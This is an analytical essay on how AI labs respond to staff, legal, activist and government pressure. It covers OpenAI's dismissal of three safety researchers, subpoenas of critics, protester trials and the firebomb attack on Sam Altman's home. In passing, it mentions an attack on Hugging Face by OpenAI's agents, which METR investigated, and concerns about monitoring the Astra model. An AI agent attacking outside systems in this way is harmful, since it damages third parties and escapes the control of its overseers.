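Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies during the same months, and Google DeepMind's appeared days before the Seoul summit. Johnston did not "sense much urgency or rigor" in the policies companies had published by February 2025.

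Amodei names no practice that spread this way and gives no figures, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic improves the industry. Labs could test the claim by checking whether candidates gave their reasons before managers first discussed the practice. Competition for talent also did not stop four labs from weakening their promises to pause. If candidates did not turn Anthropic down over this, its rivals had little reason to fear losing candidates by doing the same.

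### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. METR had published its report in late August.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

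*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares the company's account with the different ones the researchers gave. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said the researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

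All three denied leaking to the press any concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. In their October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They feared that OpenAI would use the case to limit outside investigators' access.

Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A lab has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and working on safety does not excuse a serious breach. But even a justified firing can frighten other employees if they do not know which rule their colleagues broke. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

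The case also shows a weakness in relying on pressure from staff. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people at once in 2023, but it could replace three. Employees with safety concerns are therefore best protected when many of them speak together, but often only the few who worked on a particular test or incident have the most useful information.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main pressure | Demand | Response | Durability by late 2026 |
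|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Press, staff, Altman's embarrassment | Let former staff criticize the company | Most released within six days | No known reversal |
| OpenAI restructuring, 2024–25 | Attorneys general, former staff, lawsuit | Keep nonprofit control | Plan reversed in four months, binding terms in ten | Terms remain in force |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Staff, customers | Limit military uses | Surveillance wording added in three days | Outsiders cannot check |
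| Child safety, 2025 | Lawsuit, regulators | Protect young users | Parental controls in 34 days | Expanded in January 2026 |
| Cognition, 2024 | Watchdog | Publish a safety policy | No policy found | Nothing to sustain |
| Seoul commitments, 2024–25 | Governments, watchdog | Publish a safety policy | Many published, some late | Four labs weakened pause pledges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Press, politicians, protesters | Publish safety reports on time | Short report in three weeks | Reports at launch by November 2025, with a law since |
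| AI Safety Index, 2024–26 | Public grades | Improve safety practices | Most scores rose at first | Leading labs' scores flat since December 2025 |
| Altman's firing, 2023 | Staff, investors | Bring Altman back | Reinstated within days | Still chief executive |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Staff and executives | Government help to slow AI | Leaders endorsed slower progress in September | Too early to judge |

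Labs appear to have responded far more to these pressures than to the campaigns against their leaders. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because most of these cases are well known because the lab acted, while failed complaints by employees or customers rarely leave a record. The demands were also easier to meet. Nobody in the cases in the table asked a lab to stop training models, as the hunger strikers outside Anthropic did, so the gap may reflect the size of the demand more than the type of pressure.

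Some cases in the table also involved personal pressure. Altman apologized in his own name over the exit agreements and the Pentagon deal, and Raine's parents sued both him and the company. The responses in these three cases were among the fastest. Altman may have acted quickly because the criticism was personal, or critics may have focused on him because the underlying complaint was already damaging OpenAI.

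The fairest comparison is between cases where the demand was the same, such as publishing a safety policy. A small watchdog asked Cognition for one and apparently got nothing. Governments asked sixteen companies, and most eventually published something, though the quality varied. California now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine those that break the rules. The comparison is rough because Cognition had not joined the Seoul promise and differs from the large labs in other ways. But it suggests that a watchdog will get further by holding companies to a promise they made to a government than by asking on its own for a new one.

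## Retaliation, security and violence in the AI case

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, which had helped publish the dossier on Sam Altman. Answering a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, takes time and money even if a group has nothing to hide.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The best-known recipient of OpenAI's subpoenas was Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had criticized OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, the California bill that requires large AI developers to publish safety information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy arriving at dinnertime with the subpoena. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Calvin thought OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate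 critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in that lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for some of what OpenAI requested. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and a company fighting a rival in court may ask who is helping that rival. It is harder to see how messages about a state transparency bill related to the case. The explanation also fits the Midas Project poorly. Kwon suggested that the group had formed suddenly around the time Musk sued, but Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Futurism reports that Johnston also said OpenAI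 could have learned this by asking.

The lawsuit ended without settling the argument, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The subpoenas hurt the critics. Johnston said that after news coverage of the dispute, insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project. OpenAI was hurt too, since Joshua Achiam, one of its senior staff, publicly said the subpoenas did not seem great. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

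Personal criticism of Altman probably did not provoke these demands. Encode had campaigned mainly about OpenAI's structure and legislation, yet it received much the same demand as the group behind the Altman dossier. Opposition to the restructuring more likely provoked them, and a campaign that never mentioned Altman might have drawn the same response.

### Protesters on trial

In June 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI, for helping to chain and lock the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI development. The San Francisco District Attorney listed the offenses as interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer had planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm.

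A judge sentenced Stop AI activist Kaufmyn to jail. Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI* says she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Two other Stop AI activists, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, were awaiting trial on related charges in December 2025. That month, police arrested Reichstadter again for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

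These prosecutions are weak evidence of backlash. The state charged Kaufmyn with blocking a building, a charge she could have expected, and her penalty was far lighter than the SHAC activists' prison terms. She told Gazetteer SF that she would keep organizing from jail. If anything, the trial brought attention to a group that had struggled to get it. Stop AI has also used the courts for publicity. In November 2025, a member of its defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, according to KQED.

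### Money for elections

The AI industry has also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes differing state AI laws and supports a single national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

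The network's link to activism is uncertain. It started before the hunger strikes of September 2025 and the marches of 2026, so those protests cannot have provoked it. Its choice of Bores suggests its donors were worried about laws. Activists may have contributed indirectly by making such laws more likely, but then the spending would be a response to their success with legislators rather than to their treatment of executives. The industry is also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

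### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a man threw an incendiary device at Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he came to California to kill Altman and threatened to burn down the headquarters with people inside. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California also says, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

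Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and two federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that Ward also said her client had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" to deal with the danger of AI.

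A judge kept the suspect in custody, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but put public safety first, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The bail ruling did not decide his guilt. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, in case he had help.

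On July 8, the court heard that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment in place of prosecution. The defense said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that it was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justified a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

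Two days later, police arrested two people after gunfire near Altman's home but booked them only for negligently firing a gun, and OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). The San Francisco Police Department's announcement, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044*, did not say that anyone had aimed at Altman. News reports often mention the gunfire as a second attack, but it should not count as an attack on an AI leader unless better evidence appears.

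### How the protest groups responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their public online forums. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server over two years, including one in December 2025 that read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. A moderator had warned him that advocating violence was grounds for removal, and PauseAI banned him after the attack.

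Stop AI said he had joined its forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but it also caused the group to lose track of someone who had asked a worrying question.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, a Stop AI cofounder, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

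Some Stop AI members became anxious about being linked to the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organizing more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She then had to divide her time between that work and questions about a man who, as far as she knew, had little to do with her group.

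The people who lost that time had followed the law, and the loss hurt their cause. It does not seem to have stopped them, since the Stop the AI Race marchers returned in July.

### Security and safety policy after the attack

Labs presumably tightened their security after the attack, but they rarely publish the details. American companies had already been spending more to protect their leaders since a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, so a larger security budget at an AI lab would not show how much of the increase came from threats over AI.

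Altman published a blog post on the evening of the attack with a photograph of his husband and child, whom he usually keeps out of public view. He wrote that fear of AI was justified and called for new policy to help people through "a difficult economic transition". *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also asked for calmer "rhetoric and tactics". The post did not promise any change in how OpenAI tests or releases its models.

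No public evidence connects any later safety measure at a lab to the attack either. A lab that had adopted a measure because of the attack would have good reason to hide the connection, since admitting it would reward violence. But the measures labs announced later in 2026 have better explanations, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, pressure from staff and new laws. The attack therefore scores below zero on the scale of outcomes, because it produced no known safety gain, brought peaceful groups under suspicion and gave executives a new reason to avoid strangers.

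### Does harsh criticism raise the risk of violence?

In response to the attack, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some of what people were saying was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*).

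Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made the argument in more detail to Goldman. She said that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalized by hearing that extinction is imminent, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence. If people believe that a few executives are about to kill everyone, an attack can seem like self-defense. The document that prosecutors describe would fit this explanation, as would Kirchner's background in the same movement.

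The main difficulty with treating warnings about extinction from AI as incitement is that the rule would also apply to AI executives, who have issued the same warnings. In 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic's prospectus contained a similar warning. Someone could become terrified of AI without ever hearing from a protester.

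American law sets a much higher bar. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish advocacy only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Reporting on Altman's business interests, suing him or asking Amodei to stop training models falls far short of that standard. Critics also cannot hold leaders accountable without naming them. At about the time of the attack, The New Yorker published a long critical investigation of Altman based on interviews with more than 100 people. If prosecutors are right that Moreno-Gama spent weeks planning the attack, the article came too late to have given him the idea.

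Still, lawful speech can raise the risk of violence, and a single attack is weak evidence of how much. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of happening in a given year if harsh criticism makes no difference, and a 40% chance if it does. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing an attack, favor the second by only two to one. The evidence of mental illness makes the effect of criticism even harder to judge, because psychosis and frightening ideas about AI could both have contributed, and removing either might have been enough to prevent the attack.

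Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign for a pause. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment and lead to more extreme behavior at the margins. That is plausible, and it supports Sizemore's argument for peaceful outlets, but nobody has tested it on AI activists.

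Most of this dispute is about predictions of doom, which need not name anyone. Weiss-Blatt's example was a film in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive smarter-than-human AI. A campaign could also attack Altman's honesty without predicting extinction. Predicting extinction and blaming an executive for it is probably the most dangerous approach, because people hear both that they are about to die and whose fault it is. Campaigners who name leaders can reduce that danger by criticizing particular decisions, demanding something the leader can do, and staying away from homes.

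Lab security teams could help settle the question by comparing how many threats they record after a critical article about a leader, after a general warning of catastrophe, and after news of layoffs.

### Whether leaders became quieter

Johnston had worried that punishing leaders for talking about risk would teach them to keep quiet. If fear of violence had the same effect, their statements should have become blander after April 2026.

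On catastrophic risk, however, lab leaders spoke out after the attack. Hassabis proposed a standards body in July, and Amodei called for slower progress in September. Models were improving quickly and serious incidents were accumulating, so the leaders had more to warn about. Attacks and protests plainly did not silence them, though these developments could have masked a small chilling effect.

The pressure to soften the message was stronger on jobs. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicted it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. A week after the attack, Lehane said the industry needed to explain much better why AI would be good for people and their families. He criticized both "doomers" and optimists who promise everyone a life of painting at the beach.

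Fear of violence was only one possible reason for leaders to soften their public statements. An NBC News poll had found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, which is a commercial and political problem for a company like OpenAI. The layoffs that leaders had predicted had also not arrived. In a survey of 6,000 executives published that February, the vast majority reported little effect from AI on their operations, and American unemployment was 4.3% in March. A leader who tones down a prediction for that reason may be correcting a mistake.

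Not every AI leader softened their public statements. Three days after the attack, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark told a conference that AI would change the world "in a vast way" and that the economy would have to change substantially with it. Press coverage may give leaders another reason for caution, because it can exaggerate their warnings. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei's warning covered half of all white-collar jobs, although it had been about entry-level ones.

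There is less evidence on whether leaders became harder to reach. Reichstadter got no response from Amodei during the 2025 hunger strike, so protesters already had little access. Executives still give speeches and interviews, but organizers can screen the audience and agree on topics beforehand. Counting how often each leader took unscreened questions from the public before and after April 2026 would be a better test than counting public appearances.
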